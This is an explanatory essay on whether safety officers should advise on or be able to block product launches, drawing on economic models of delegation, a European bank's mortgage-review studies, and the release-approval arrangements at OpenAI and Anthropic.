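When the board chooses how widely to release a model, it can adjust its decision more finely to the advice it gets. But it can't rely on precise advice from a cautious officer with a known bias of 0.1, just as the House couldn't rely on the committee's padded budget requests.

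She can still say "narrow" or "wide". In the most informative equilibrium, she says "wide" when θ is above ½ + 2*b*, which is 0.7. The board chooses 0.85 when she says "wide" and 0.35 when she says "narrow". Its average loss is 0.031, about three times the 0.010 it would lose by giving her full authority. This agrees with Dessein's finding that delegation beats advice when the expert's bias is small.

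Advice does better than a right to block if a block means no release. Under that right, the board's loss is 0.044. When the officer advises "narrow", the board makes a narrow release, whereas a block leaves it with none. This kind of right to block beats advice only when the bias is between about 0.21 and 0.27, and above that range the board is better off with no officer at all. If a block instead leads to a sensible narrow release, the board's loss is only 0.026 at a bias of 0.1, slightly less than with advice.

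### When the principal has some information of her own

Garfagnini and colleagues show that when the principal also has her own signal, she does better with advice than with a rule requiring both sides to agree before a project goes ahead.

The table assumes that good and bad projects are equally likely, that a good one is worth 1 to the principal and a bad one −1, and that she and the expert each see a separate score of the kind described above. If she relied only on her own score, she would get 0.250 on average. Garfagnini and colleagues prove the ranking for experts who lean towards accepting, and the figures for the other two experts come from the same equations.

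| The expert values a good project at | Principal's payoff if both must agree | Principal's payoff with "accept" or "reject" as advice |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (leans towards accepting) | 0.284 | 0.293 |
| 1 (shares the principal's aims) | 0.296 | 0.313 |
| 0.5 (leans towards rejecting) | 0.267 | 0.293 |

The principal loses most from a mutual veto when the expert is cautious, as safety officers often are. Under the veto, she can't go ahead over the expert's objection even when her score is excellent. With advice, she overrules the expert when her score is very high or very low and follows the recommendation otherwise. The expert knows this and so makes the recommendation with those intermediate cases in mind.

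Asking for advice also does as well as the arrangement in which the principal hands over the decision only when her own signal is inconclusive. If the expert can also give a third answer, such as "borderline", advice does better.

### When the question is when to launch

For many launches, only the timing is in question. *Timing Decisions in Organizations* (Grenadier, Malenko and Malenko, 2016) models a principal who decides when to start a project and an expert who knows its quality and can advise her at every moment. She can wait as long as she likes, but she can't undo a start. The main finding is that the direction of the expert's bias determines whether she can rely on advice.

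The project costs *I* and brings in θ*X*, where θ is its quality and *X* is something that everyone can see, such as the size of the market. *X* drifts and fluctuates at random. If the principal knew θ, she would start when *X* first reached

[β/(β − 1)] × *I*/θ.

Here β is a number above 1 that depends on the discount rate and on how *X* grows and fluctuates, so β/(β − 1) is also above 1. The principal waits until the project would bring in more than it costs, because once she starts, she can no longer wait to see how the market develops.

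The expert gets an extra *b* when the project starts, so he acts as though it cost *I* − *b*, and would start when *X* reached

[β/(β − 1)] × (*I* − *b*)/θ.

If *b* is negative, he wants to start later than she does. A cautious safety officer fits this case if he counts the possible harm from every launch as an added cost.

Grenadier and colleagues plot an example in which *I* is 1, *b* is −0.25, and θ is equally likely to take any value between 0.15 and 1. Their other parameters make β about 2.09, so the factor is about 1.92. For a product with a θ of 0.5, the board would launch when *X* reached 3.84, and the officer would launch when it reached 4.79.

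Suppose the officer says "wait" until *X* reaches 4.79 and then says "launch". The board can work out that θ is 0.5 and that it should have launched at 3.84. But it can't go back, and further delay would make things worse, so it launches at once. The officer gets the timing she wants by being honest, so she has no reason to mislead the board.

The board could launch while she is still saying "wait". It would avoid her delay but lose her information, which becomes less useful over time. Each time *X* reaches a new high and she still says "wait", the board can rule out the products she would have launched by then. When *X* reaches 9.59, θ can only be between 0.15 and 0.25. Knowing only this, the board would want to launch at 1.92/0.20, which is also 9.59, so it launches whatever she says. With full authority, she would hold back the weakest products until *X* reached almost 16.

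The result is the same as under the best rule the board could have committed to in advance, which is to let her choose the moment up to a cut-off. Delegation therefore adds nothing, and handing over the decision for good is worse because it removes the cut-off. This holds only if the officer's bias is not too large. In this example, the board stops waiting for an officer who puts the cost of a launch above about 1.74.

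Grenadier and colleagues also give an example without a fluctuating market, which allows a comparison with the earlier losses. The best launch date is equally likely to be any time between 1 and 2, the board's loss is the square of the gap between the actual and best dates, and the officer wants to launch ⅛ later than the board does. The board follows her recommendation until 1⅞ and launches then if she has not spoken. Its average loss is 0.0130, the same as under the best menu at this bias, compared with 0.0156 under full authority. With no advice the board would lose 0.083, and if she could speak only once, at the start, it would lose 0.0365. So about a third of the benefit of advice here comes from her ability to wait before speaking.

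None of this works for an expert who wants to launch early. Suppose the product head would like to launch ⅛ sooner than the board. If he says "launch" at the moment he prefers, the board infers that it should wait another ⅛, and it is free to do so. He would therefore speak sooner, and the board would trust him less. In the main model, talking to such an expert over time is no better than talking to him once at the start. Delegation is better than advice if his bias is small. It is better still for the board to keep control until *X* reaches a certain level and then hand him the decision. In the market example, that level is about 2.40 if his bias is 0.25.

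An earlier version of the paper, Grenadier, Malenko and Malenko (2015), adds that, for biases of the same size, the principal does better with an expert who prefers to act late. This suggests that advice is enough for a cautious officer whose only concern is the launch date. After launch, however, she may prefer to act early, withdrawing the model sooner than the board would. If she advises the board to withdraw it immediately, the board can always wait another week. On this logic, a formal power is more useful for stopping a model already in use than for delaying its release.

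In the model, the board knows the officer's bias, and the officer knows θ from the start. If the board might also learn θ from another source, the officer recommends launching sooner because she gains less by holding out.

### Can power make advice less believable?

Where advice would be enough, adding a right to block may do harm, even though the officer can still give advice. Levit (2017), in *When Words Speak Louder Without Actions*, finds that a well-informed adviser can lose influence by gaining the power to intervene.

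In his model, the informed party recommends a size for a project. The other party, who prefers larger projects, chooses the size. The informed party can then change it, at a cost that rises with the size of the change. Suppose a safety officer can trim a release in this way. Because trimming is costly, she never trims all the way to the size she prefers. Management therefore starts with a wider release than it wants and lets her trim it to about the size it does want. She anticipates this and exaggerates the danger, so management believes her less.

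Management also learns from what she does. If she leaves a wide release alone, the danger was probably small, and if she trims it, she has saved management from a mistake. Either way, management has a reason to ignore her advice and wait to see whether she acts. In a 2019 summary of the research, Levit writes that this harm to communication is greatest when intervention is easy or the conflict is severe, which is when the power to intervene looks most useful.

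This argument is stronger against a power to trim than against a veto. Levit notes that the cycle of overshooting and exaggeration arises because intervention in his model is more flexible than a veto. An officer who can only stop a release can't trim an excessive one, so management gains nothing by overshooting and risks a block. He adds that in Matthews's model, where the veto holder's private information is about her own preferences, a veto threat can only improve communication.

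### When management is more eager than the board

The equivalence between advice and a block assumed that whoever hears the advice wants what the board wants. Suppose instead that management decides and would launch whenever *q* is below 0.07. When the officer says "hold", management infers the same average *q* as the board did, 0.06. This is below management's limit, so it launches. The board gets 0.20, the same as with no officer. If the officer can block the launch, the board gets 0.30.

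The officer can't solve this by saving her warnings for the worst cases. If she said "hold" only when *q* was above 0.06, the average *q* in those cases would be 0.07, and management would be just willing to follow her advice. But management knows she would also want to say "hold" when *q* was 0.05.

Advice fails here once management's limit is above 0.06. Management with a limit of 0.055 is also more eager than the board, but it would follow the expert's advice, so a veto would add nothing. Advice alone is therefore enough if management's limit is on the same side of 0.06 as the board's, even if their aims don't match exactly.

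The timing result has a similar limit. In the market example, the officer puts the cost of a launch at 1.25 and the board puts it at 1. Suppose management puts it at 0.7. Management is then unwilling to wait as long as the officer would like, and launches when *X* reaches 2.33, whatever she says. The board gets about 65% of what it would get if it knew θ and decided for itself. If the officer can instead veto each proposed launch until she is ready, the board gets about 96%. She delays some products too long, but by much less than management would have rushed them.

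The board could instead hear the officer's advice directly and then give management orders. In the launch example, that would work as well as a block, as long as the advice reaches the board unaltered and the board has time to act on it. Giving the officer a right to block saves the board from making every decision it doesn't trust management to make.

### Obstruction as a source of information

A veto can also produce information when advice produces none. When the board is deciding how much to release, a cautious officer with a bias of 0.25 or more can't say anything the board would believe, so the board ignores her and releases 0.5.

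Suppose the release can be no wider than 0.35 unless the officer with a bias of 0.25 puts the matter on the agenda. Once she does, the board can choose any release. This is gatekeeping, and it makes her decision informative because she loses control of the matter by opening it. She opens it only when θ is above 0.9, so the board infers that θ is 0.95 on average and releases 0.95. The board's average loss falls from 0.083 to 0.070.

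This depends on the board respecting her refusal. When she keeps the matter closed, θ is 0.45 on average, so the board would like to override her and release 0.45, which would reduce its expected loss by 0.1², or 0.01. If the board could override her without penalty, it would always do so, and her refusal would be only advice. If it could never override, an officer who was far more cautious could keep every release at 0.35, and the board's expected loss would be 0.106.

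The board does best with something between advice and a binding veto, which is a veto it can override at a loss. Suppose the delay and embarrassment of an override lower its payoff by 0.015. The board then respects the veto of the officer with a bias of 0.25. It overrides the officer who never opens anything, because it learns nothing from her refusal, and moving from 0.35 to 0.5 raises its payoff by 0.0225, which is more than the override takes away.

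The same reasoning applies to a legislature whose committees can block bills by not acting on them. The House of Representatives can "discharge" a committee, or take a bill away from it without its consent. If discharge were easy, a committee's refusal to act would matter little. In theory, then, the House should make discharge somewhat difficult but not impossible, and it would discharge only committees whose behaviour gives it no information. Other committees would have real power to keep bills off the floor, although no rule gives them the final decision.

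This doesn't mean the expert should speak before there is a proposal. Suppose the board first proposes a release of 0.7, and the same officer can accept it or reject it, in which case the release is 0.35. She accepts when θ is above 0.775, which is far more often than she would have raised the matter herself.

| Arrangement, with a bias of 0.25 | Board's average loss | Officer's average loss |
|---|---|---|
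| Advice only | 0.083 | 0.146 |
| Gatekeeping, with 0.35 as the default | 0.070 | 0.087 |
| Veto over a proposal of 0.7, with 0.35 as the default | 0.049 | 0.076 |

Both sides do better with the veto. Under gatekeeping, the officer knows the board will go to 0.95 if she lets it, so she keeps the matter closed in many cases where both sides would prefer 0.7 to 0.35. With a veto, the board has to propose first, so it can't take advantage of her consent.

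Crombez and colleagues reach the same ranking in their models of collective decisions. They find that gatekeeping is *Pareto-dominated* by an ordinary veto: giving the same actor a veto instead would leave nobody worse off and somebody better off. Written gatekeeping rights are rare, which fits this finding. A committee that obstructs bills in practice can usually do so because bypassing it is inconvenient.

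### Does a veto make the expert investigate?

If the officer has to study the test results to learn *q*, a right to block can give her a reason to study them. The management that launches whenever *q* is below 0.07 ignores her whatever she finds, so if she can only advise, she gains nothing by studying the results. If she can block, learning *q* is worth 0.25 to her. Levit cites a related result by the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, who showed that a principal who commits not to overrule an agent encourages him to gather information.

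But a veto can also let a strict officer avoid studying the tests. Suppose the board decides for itself, and the officer rates the harm from an accident at 40, while the board rates it at 20. On the same scale, she rates the effort of studying the tests at 0.2. The board can see whether she has studied them, but not what she found.

If the officer can block launches, she blocks them all without reading the tests, which gives her 0. If she studied the tests and allowed only the launches she approved of, she would get 0.156 before subtracting her effort and −0.044 after. Because she blocks every launch, the board also gets 0, compared with 0.20 if it had no officer.

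If the officer can only advise and hasn't studied the tests, the board ignores her and launches, which gives her −0.6 on average. If she studies them and says "hold", the average *q* is 0.0525, just above the board's limit, so the board follows her advice. Studying gives her −0.044 rather than −0.6, so she does it, and the board gets 0.234.

The strict officer who can only advise has to investigate, because the launch she dislikes will go ahead if she does nothing. Ball and Gao credit two earlier papers, one by Li and one by Gerardi and Yariv, with the point that an undesirable default can encourage people to gather information. A veto gives her a default she likes, which she can get without investigating.

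The range of options also affects whether the expert gathers information. In the earlier comparison with a menu, a halt right made the officer read the tests because it left out the moderate releases. Szalay (2005), in *The Economics of Clear Advice and Extreme Options*, shows that a principal may want to rule out moderate decisions even when the two sides would always agree once they had the facts. Szalay suggests that this can explain why a fund manager might agree to pay a large fine for tracking the market index. A manager with good information would seldom want to track the index, so the fine gives him a reason to become informed.

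Ball and Gao find that a principal may also want to add an extreme option to a menu, even one that both sides consider too extreme in every state. The expert uses it only after learning that the state is very high or, if he leans the other way, very low. The chance to use it gives him another reason to investigate. A right to halt a release might serve this purpose if the officer could also choose among several narrower releases. In Ball and Gao's example, though, adding an extreme option helps the principal only when information is very hard to acquire.

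The choice of officer may matter as much as her powers. *Optimally Biased Expertise* (Ilinov, Matveenko and colleagues, 2022) studies experts whose opinions differ from the principal's before either has looked at the evidence. A principal who leans towards one action, such as a board inclined to launch, does best with an expert who leans the same way but less strongly. Because she is closer to undecided, she has more to gain from looking at the evidence, and the extra information outweighs the harm from her different opinion.

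An expert without formal power may work harder for another reason. In Gilligan and Krehbiel's model, a committee studies a subject more when the House can't amend its bills. That model assumes the House can use what the committee has learned to improve any policy. Hirsch et al. (2011), in *Policy-Specific Information and Informal Agenda Power*, assume instead that the committee's work improves only the bill it has drafted, and they get the opposite result. A committee whose bills the House can amend freely works harder, because it can get its way only by writing a bill good enough that the House prefers not to amend it. A safety officer who can only advise may be in a similar position. If she wants a narrower release, she has to work out a version that management would adopt, while an officer with a veto can block the release without proposing an alternative.

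## What has been measured where reviewers can only block?

The clearest measurement comes from a bank where risk managers could refuse a mortgage but not grant one that nobody had proposed. Their involvement cut defaults by more than half, although they knew no more than the loan officers whose proposals they reviewed. Good measurements are much harder to find outside finance.

### A bank that moved its review threshold

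*Playing the Devil's Advocate* (Berg, 2015) studied about 75,000 mortgage applications to a large European bank between February 2008 and September 2011. The more detailed figures come from the working paper of the same name (Berg, 2014).

A loan officer collected the applicant's details and entered them into the bank's software. The software gave the application a rating from 1 (best) to 12 and calculated the loan-to-value ratio, the loan as a percentage of the home's value. It rejected the few applications rated 9 or worse. The loan officer could approve most of the others himself, but the riskier ones, about 11% of the total, also needed a risk manager's approval.

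The bank paid loan officers according to how much they lent. Risk managers received a fixed salary and took the blame if too many borrowers defaulted. An implicit commitment to accept a certain share of applications kept them from refusing too many. They accepted about 80% of the applications they reviewed.

Berg studied an approval requirement, not a halt right. Risk managers usually decided within a day or two, so their silence probably made little difference, but the results cannot show how well a halt right would have worked.

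Within two years, 2.81% of loans that needed no review defaulted, compared with 3.18% of reviewed loans. We can learn little about the effect of review from this comparison, because the reviewed loans were riskier to begin with. Berg needed to know how many of them would have defaulted without review.

A policy change in May 2009 helped him find out. Before then, only loans above 100% of the home's value needed a risk manager's approval. Afterward, applicants rated 6 or 7 also needed it to borrow more than 90% of the value, and those rated 8 needed it to borrow more than 72%.

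### Two ways to isolate the effect of review

A *difference-in-differences* design compares the change in outcomes in a group affected by a new rule with the change in a group that wasn't. The table shows default rates for loans of 90% to 100% of the home's value. Applicants rated 5 never needed approval for these loans, while those rated 6 to 8 needed it from May 2009. The last column is an original calculation of what the default rates would have been if they had fallen in every row in the same proportion as for rating 5.

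| Rating | Defaults before May 2009 | Defaults from May 2009 | Expected without the new rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9.36% | 4.36% | 4.4% |
| 6 | 14.15% | 2.54% | 6.6% |
| 7 | 17.44% | 3.46% | 8.1% |
| 8 | 15.97% | 4.84% | 7.4% |

Defaults more than halved even for rating 5, probably because the economy was recovering, so a simple before-and-after comparison would have overstated the risk managers' effect. Using all the loans, Berg estimates that review cut the odds of default by about 60%, which is nearly the same as a 60% fall in the default rate because defaults are so rare.

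The estimate assumes that the two groups' default rates would have changed in the same proportion without the new rule. Berg finds no sign that the rates were diverging before May 2009. He also finds that the extra fall happened suddenly when the rule changed, which makes a gradual effect of the recovery a less likely explanation.

Something else might still have changed for the same applicants in the same month. A *regression discontinuity* design avoids this problem by comparing cases on either side of a threshold during the same period. The assumption is that cases close to the threshold would have had similar outcomes if the rule had treated them alike.

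From May 2009, the threshold for loans of 90% to 100% lay between ratings 5 and 6. Borrowers rated 6 would be expected to default more often than those rated 5, and before the change they did. Afterwards, their default rate was 2.54%, compared with 4.36% for borrowers rated 5. Berg extends the trend in default rates on each side up to the threshold and estimates that review cut the odds of default by 66%, or the default rate by about 2.8 percentage points.

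Only eight ratings were in use, so borrowers on either side of the threshold were a full grade apart, and the estimate depends on how Berg draws the trends. But when he used wider or narrower ranges of ratings, or curves instead of straight lines, the reduction in the odds stayed between 67% and 78%. Bank staff also told him that they used the threshold only to decide which applications needed review, not for other purposes such as setting prices.

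### Did the bank refuse too many loans?

A risk manager could eliminate defaults by refusing every application, so a fall in defaults doesn't prove that the bank gained. About 43% of the applications that needed no review ended in a loan, compared with 28% of those that needed it. Review did not cause all of this gap, because the applicants also differed and some of those the bank approved borrowed elsewhere. If risk managers had refused a fifth of otherwise similar applications, the share ending in a loan would have fallen only from 43% to about 34%. Berg doesn't separately estimate how much review reduced the bank's lending.

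Berg roughly estimates whether the refused loans would have been profitable. If refusals removed a third of the loans and halved the default rate on the rest, the refused loans would have defaulted at twice the average rate, or 10% given an average of 5% over two years. His working paper gives 15%, which is what his formula would give if risk managers refused a fifth of the loans, not a third.

The bank expected to recover about 69% of a typical reviewed loan after a default, so defaults of 10% to 15% over two years would have cost it about 1.5% to 2.3% of the refused lending each year. Its average margin was around 1%, so it probably gained from the refusals, although not much if the default rate was near 10%.

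DeYoung (2014), in *Session on "Risk Management"*, points out that the bank introduced the stricter rule in a downturn, when defaults were high. He asks whether the same rule would be efficient in an expansion, and notes that its effects on the bank's earnings, growth and mix of loans are unknown.

### Different aims and the same information

The risk managers had no private information about the borrowers. They all worked in one city, never spoke to applicants, and relied on documents and answers from the loan officers. In slides for a 2014 talk, Berg describes the arrangement as "same information, different incentives". He compares the risk manager to the devil's advocate, whose job in the Catholic Church was to argue against making someone a saint. The Church rarely rejected a candidate, because the prospect of facing the devil's advocate discouraged weak proposals. Similarly, defaults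 may have fallen partly because loan officers anticipated refusals.

An alternative explanation is that risk managers had more experience. If so, review should have helped most when the loan officer was inexperienced. Berg finds no such difference, but the test is weak. He estimates that review cut the odds of default by about 60% for inexperienced loan officers. If that estimate is correct, his figures are consistent with a reduction of roughly 10% to 80% for experienced ones.

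His examples also suggest that some risk managers found information that the loan officers had missed or ignored. One noticed that an applicant's rental income appeared twice on the application. Another asked for the CVs of a young couple who had fixed-term jobs and no savings, and approved the loan because of their education and internships. The loan officers could have done the same, but they had less reason to. So the difference in aims may have improved the bank's information as well as how the bank used it.

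This changes the usual argument for a veto, because the blocker has to know more than the principal but not necessarily more than the proposer. Suppose that in the launch example, management knows the probability of an accident, *q*, as well as the safety officer does, and would launch whenever *q* is below 0.07. The board gets 0.2625 if management decides alone and 0.30 if the officer can block, so her veto is worth 0.0375 to the board even though she tells nobody anything new.

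If management shared the board's limit of 0.05, management alone would get the board 0.3125. Giving the officer a veto would lower this to 0.30, because she would block some launches that the board wanted. When management is well informed, the board should therefore give the officer a veto only if management's aims are further from the board's than the officer's are.

The bank could also have changed how it paid its loan officers. DeYoung argues that banks pay for volume because this makes loan officers good at selling loans, and that it can be efficient to let them specialise in selling while risk managers catch the mistakes.

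### Changing the figures to get past a cut-off

If only some cases go to a reviewer, a proposer can try to avoid review by changing which group his case falls into. *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2020) shows how people can do this even when a computer applies the cut-off. The study covers nearly 250,000 loan applications at a bank where loan officers entered the figures but could not overrule the resulting decision. The bank automatically rejected applications below the cut-off rather than sending them for review.

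An earlier version, *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2013), describes the method in detail. The loan officers could earn a bonus of up to 25% of their salary, based on the loans they made but not on whether borrowers repaid them. When the software rejected an application, the loan officer could change the figures and try again. The bank's official records kept only the last attempt, but one risk-management system stored them all, which most loan officers didn't know.

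In one case in May 2009, the software rejected an application for a €4,000 loan from someone with debts of €23,000. The loan officer raised the applicant's recorded monthly income by €50, which made no difference, and then lowered the recorded debts to €10,000, which was enough. He next tried debts of €19,000, and the software rejected the application again, so he went back to €10,000 and granted the loan, having spent 13 minutes in all.

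At the start of 2009, the bank tightened the cut-off from a rating of 14 to 11 without lowering the loan officers' sales targets. The average number of attempts rose from 1.93 to 2.76 for applications first rated 12, but hardly changed for those first rated 10, which passed under both rules.

Under the old rule, 12.15% of the loans that passed at a rating of 14 after more than two attempts defaulted within a year, compared with 7.09% of those that needed one or two. At the new cut-off of 11, the figures were 10.11% and 7.83%. Some of the extra attempts may have corrected honest mistakes, but if all of them had, the loans that needed many attempts should have been no riskier than others with the same final rating. For ratings that passed by a wider margin, the difference was not statistically significant.

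The 2020 paper estimates that the incentives behind this manipulation lowered the bank's return on equity by 1.5 percentage points. It finds that many loan officers engaged in manipulation, and that those who had sold few loans did so more towards the end of the year.

These results imply that when a threshold triggers a review, the cases that fall just short of it may be more dangerous than they look, because some were manipulated to avoid review. Moving the threshold doesn't solve this, because people then manipulate cases to fall just short of the new one. A test score that decides which AI models need a safety review has the same weakness if the team that wants to release a model also runs its tests.

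How much people manipulate a threshold probably depends on what happens to cases on the wrong side of it. Manipulation seems to have been milder at the mortgage bank, where risk managers accepted most of the loans they reviewed. Berg could see the figures that loan officers first entered, and most loans whose first figures required a review still got one. When he used those figures to correct for manipulation, the estimated fall in the default rate shrank only from 3.3 to 2.9 percentage points, although the corrected estimate is less certain.

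A complete record of attempts helps in both settings. It shows a reviewer how a case arrived at its final score, and in the consumer loans, more attempts predicted a higher risk of default. Berg and colleagues conclude that banks must either remove the skewed incentives or reliably detect false figures.

### Evidence from outside finance

VoxDev's *Autonomy* concludes from a field experiment with government purchasing officers in Punjab, Pakistan, that checking purchases in advance is probably doing more harm than good in many places. It suggests giving officials more freedom and auditing them rigorously afterwards. That remedy suits purchases better than dangerous launches, where an audit may come too late.

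Many hazardous workplaces have *stop-work authority*, which lets any worker halt a job that looks unsafe. Unlike the bank's rule, this is a halt right, and the people who can stop the work are often the ones doing it.

Organisations recommend or require the authority to stop work much more readily than they measure its effects. A US National Institute of Standards and Technology rule (NIST, 2024) requires staff to stop their own work if they reasonably believe they are in imminent danger and can't remove the danger at once. Safety+Health's *Stop-work authority* advises employers to train everyone to use the power and to thank those who do. It also mentions a survey in which many employees feared retaliation for stopping work. Neither source shows how many accidents the authority prevents.

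Havinga, Bancroft and Rae (2021) report in *Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?* that few studies have examined what stopping work is like for the people who have to do it. During three months at a water utility, one of the researchers went out with six repair crews. The crews often stopped work, usually by handing the job to another crew. They saw this as finding the best way to get the job done, not as a decision about safety.

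Written procedures sometimes made the crews think about stopping but rarely made them stop. If a crew couldn't follow a procedure at a particular site, the next crew would probably have the same trouble, so handing over the job wouldn't make anyone safer. Havinga and colleagues suggest giving crews other ways to complete a job that they can arrange themselves. In delegation theory's terms, workers block more readily when the default is better than leaving the job undone. But this study of decision-making at one utility didn't measure the effect on accidents.

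Training people to object may not be enough either. According to Havinga and colleagues, some aviation programmes made people more willing to challenge a superior in exercises, but researchers have not found that such training as a whole improves safety.

The effect of a safety reform can be hard to measure. After the space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, the accident investigation board recommended that NASA create an independent technical authority with control over technical requirements and any exceptions to them. The recommendation reflects the board's view of what had gone wrong and does not measure what such an authority achieves. The shuttle's later record, 22 missions without losing a crew, is weak evidence that any reform worked. The shuttle had lost two crews in its first 113 missions, and at that rate there would have been about a two-in-three chance of 22 safe missions even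 if NASA had changed nothing.

### From thousands of loans to a few launches

Berg could measure the effect of review because the bank made 31,603 loans and recorded which defaulted within two years. By the usual statistical standards, a study needs about 900 loans with review and 900 without to have an 80% chance of detecting that review halves a default rate of 5%. If AI model launches had an accident rate of 1%, a study would need about 4,700 launches with review and 4,700 without to have the same chance of detecting that review halved it. A company that released ten major models a year would take more than 900 years to reach that total.

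The bank also had better evidence about the outcomes it never saw. Nobody knows whether a refused borrower would have repaid, but similar borrowers who fell just outside the review rule got loans without review, and some of them defaulted. A company that blocks the release of a new model may have no similar model, released without review, to compare it with.

The size of the effect at the bank is a poor guide to launches. A bad loan cost the bank about a third of the amount lent, and the bank could spread the loss over thousands of others. One bad launch might do far more damage than a hundred good ones could make up for, in which case even a small reduction in risk would be valuable.

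The explanation for the effect is more likely to carry over, since managers who gain from every launch resemble loan officers who earn a bonus on every loan. But the reviewer's incentives may differ. Defaults were common enough for the bank to notice if its risk managers were too lenient. If 2% of launches cause an accident and a company makes four launches a year, a safety officer who approves everything still has about a two-in-three chance of serving five years without an accident. If she blocks launches instead, management may complain about each one.

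It is also harder to tell whether an officer who can block model launches is too strict. The bank had many fairly similar applications each year, so it could expect its risk managers to accept a certain share of them. An officer who blocks two of four launches might be too cautious, or those two models might have been dangerous.

Manipulation is easier to study than accidents because a single launch can leave many traces of it, even if no accident occurs. A company can record every test run and change to the inputs, then check whether results tend to improve just enough to avoid a review.

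## Who can halt a frontier AI model, and who can overrule them?

At OpenAI, a committee of directors can halt a release even if management objects. At Anthropic, a safety officer and the chief executive decide together, and the company's policy does not specify whose view prevails if they disagree. Both companies paused some frontier model work in August and September 2026, but presented the pauses as their own decisions, not as the result of anyone's veto. Most outsiders who recently gained a role in reviewing models can only report what they find. The European Commission is an exception, because it has been able to restrict a model's sale in the European Union since August 2026.

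### OpenAI's committee can halt a release

Since a restructuring in October 2025, a nonprofit foundation has controlled the company that builds OpenAI's models. Kolter's Safety and Security Committee is part of the nonprofit's board, not the company's.

The committee's authority has become clearer over time. When OpenAI announced in 2024 that Kolter would chair it, the company said the committee could delay a release "along with the full board", which left unclear whether the committee could act alone. In an update for the Paris AI summit, OpenAI (2025) described the power as the committee's own. The attorneys general of California and Delaware then wrote this power into the terms on which they allowed the restructuring. Under those terms, the committee may require the company to reduce a risk and may halt a release if necessary. According to Fortune (2025), the committee could also use the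 power against less than catastrophic risks, such as a chatbot so badly designed that it would harm people's mental health.

OpenAI also agreed to give the committee a contractual right to approve the company's actions on safety and security. The contract should show whether a release can go ahead if the committee doesn't respond, but the contract isn't public. Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by lawyers at two advocacy groups that criticised the restructuring, points out that OpenAI hasn't explained what it counts as "safety and security" either. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the right covers a training run, or a model that only OpenAI's staff use.

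Kolter testified in May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that the committee had formally requested a delay twice. He said it had also delayed models many other times by asking for more data before its final review. A request for data can delay a release only if the company waits for the committee to finish. The committee's power over major releases therefore seems to work like an approval requirement in practice, although OpenAI may have waited out of courtesy. Kolter also testified that nobody had pushed back when the committee used its authority. The public doesn't know which models it delayed or why.

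### How independent is the committee?

Every director of the nonprofit except Kolter also sits on the company's board, so the other members of the committee help run the company whose releases they review. The company's directors must ignore shareholders' financial interests when they decide on safety. That should reduce this conflict of interest, but they may still find it hard to refuse a release they have spent months planning.

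According to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), within a year of the restructuring the nonprofit must have at least two directors, including Kolter, who do not sit on the company's board. That deadline falls in late October 2026. When Not For Private Gain published its report in September, OpenAI had appointed two new directors, but each sat on both boards.

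The committee also depends on the company for information. Management briefs it on safety test results, and UNB reports that Kolter may attend the company's board meetings and see its safety information. But the committee's members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone to help them oversee the company. The risk managers in Berg's bank made a large difference even though they too relied on documents from the people they were checking, the loan officers. But reviewing loans was their job, and they could compare each application with thousands of others.

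It isn't clear who could overrule the committee, because OpenAI hasn't published the resolution in which the nonprofit's board set out the committee's authority. A board can usually change the membership or powers of its own committees, so the full board might be able to get around a refusal by replacing the members who made it. The undertakings to the attorneys general would make it harder for the board to abolish the committee's power.

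### The people who study the tests can only advise

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's rulebook for severe risks, a group of staff called the Safety Advisory Group reviews each new model. The group receives one report on what the model can do and another on its safeguards, and decides whether the model has crossed a danger threshold. It can then recommend a release, ask for further tests, or recommend stronger safeguards or a different kind of release.

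These recommendations go to OpenAI's leadership, which makes the final decision. So the people who know most about the model give advice, while a committee that knows less can block leadership's decision. This division makes sense if leadership follows good advice most of the time and the committee can spot when it doesn't. To do so, the committee needs to see the group's recommendations before leadership has reworded them.

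The framework's rules cover more than the committee's published power to halt. A model with "High" capability needs adequate safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability, the more dangerous level, also needs them during development. But OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous system without comparable protection. It must then announce the change, show that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

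In May 2026, OpenAI published the *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate set of rules to comply with Californian and European law. In it, the company promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is above a level that OpenAI itself judges acceptable. According to Not For Private Gain, California can penalise OpenAI for breaking these rules, which are narrower than the older framework and apply mainly to models OpenAI has released to the public. The threat of a penalty may discourage a dangerous release, but it doesn't give anyone in California the power to stop one.

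### Anthropic's officer shares the decision

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is a staff member who carries out the company's policy on catastrophic risks. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective July 8, the officer's duties include approving relevant decisions to develop or deploy a model. The officer and the chief executive also review the company's Risk Reports, which assess the dangers of its models and explain why the company considers those dangers justified. Together they make the "ultimate determination" about whether the assessment is adequate and what the company may do next.

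The policy doesn't specify whether the officer and the chief executive must both agree or the chief executive has the last word. If both must agree, the officer can block training, internal use and release, which is more than OpenAI's committee can clearly do. If the chief executive has the last word, the officer is only an adviser. This difference matters most when the chief executive is more eager to launch than the board is, because advice may then have no effect. The policy also doesn't specify who appoints or dismisses the officer.

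Anthropic's board and Long-Term Benefit Trust normally learn of the decision afterwards. The Trust is a group of trustees who have no financial stake in the company and choose some of its directors. Both must explicitly approve the Risk Report, however, when the company's case for going ahead depends heavily on *marginal risk*, the danger its own models add to the danger that other companies' models already pose. For example, if Anthropic concluded that a model could help people make weapons, but wanted to go ahead mainly because a rival's model could help them just as well, either the board or the Trust could refuse.

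The policy doesn't say who decides whether marginal risk plays a "major role" in the argument. If the executives decide, they can avoid the extra approval by basing the argument on something else. Berg and colleagues found that loan officers did something similar by adjusting an applicant's figures to get past a cut-off. Anthropic has one protection that the bank lacked, because at least 200 employees receive the complete report and can object if they think it misrepresents the reasoning.

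The timing of approvals is another weakness. The board and the Trust approve Risk Reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months, rather than individual releases. When Anthropic releases a much more capable model between reports, it promises to publish an analysis of the risks, but the policy doesn't require the board or the Trust to approve that analysis.

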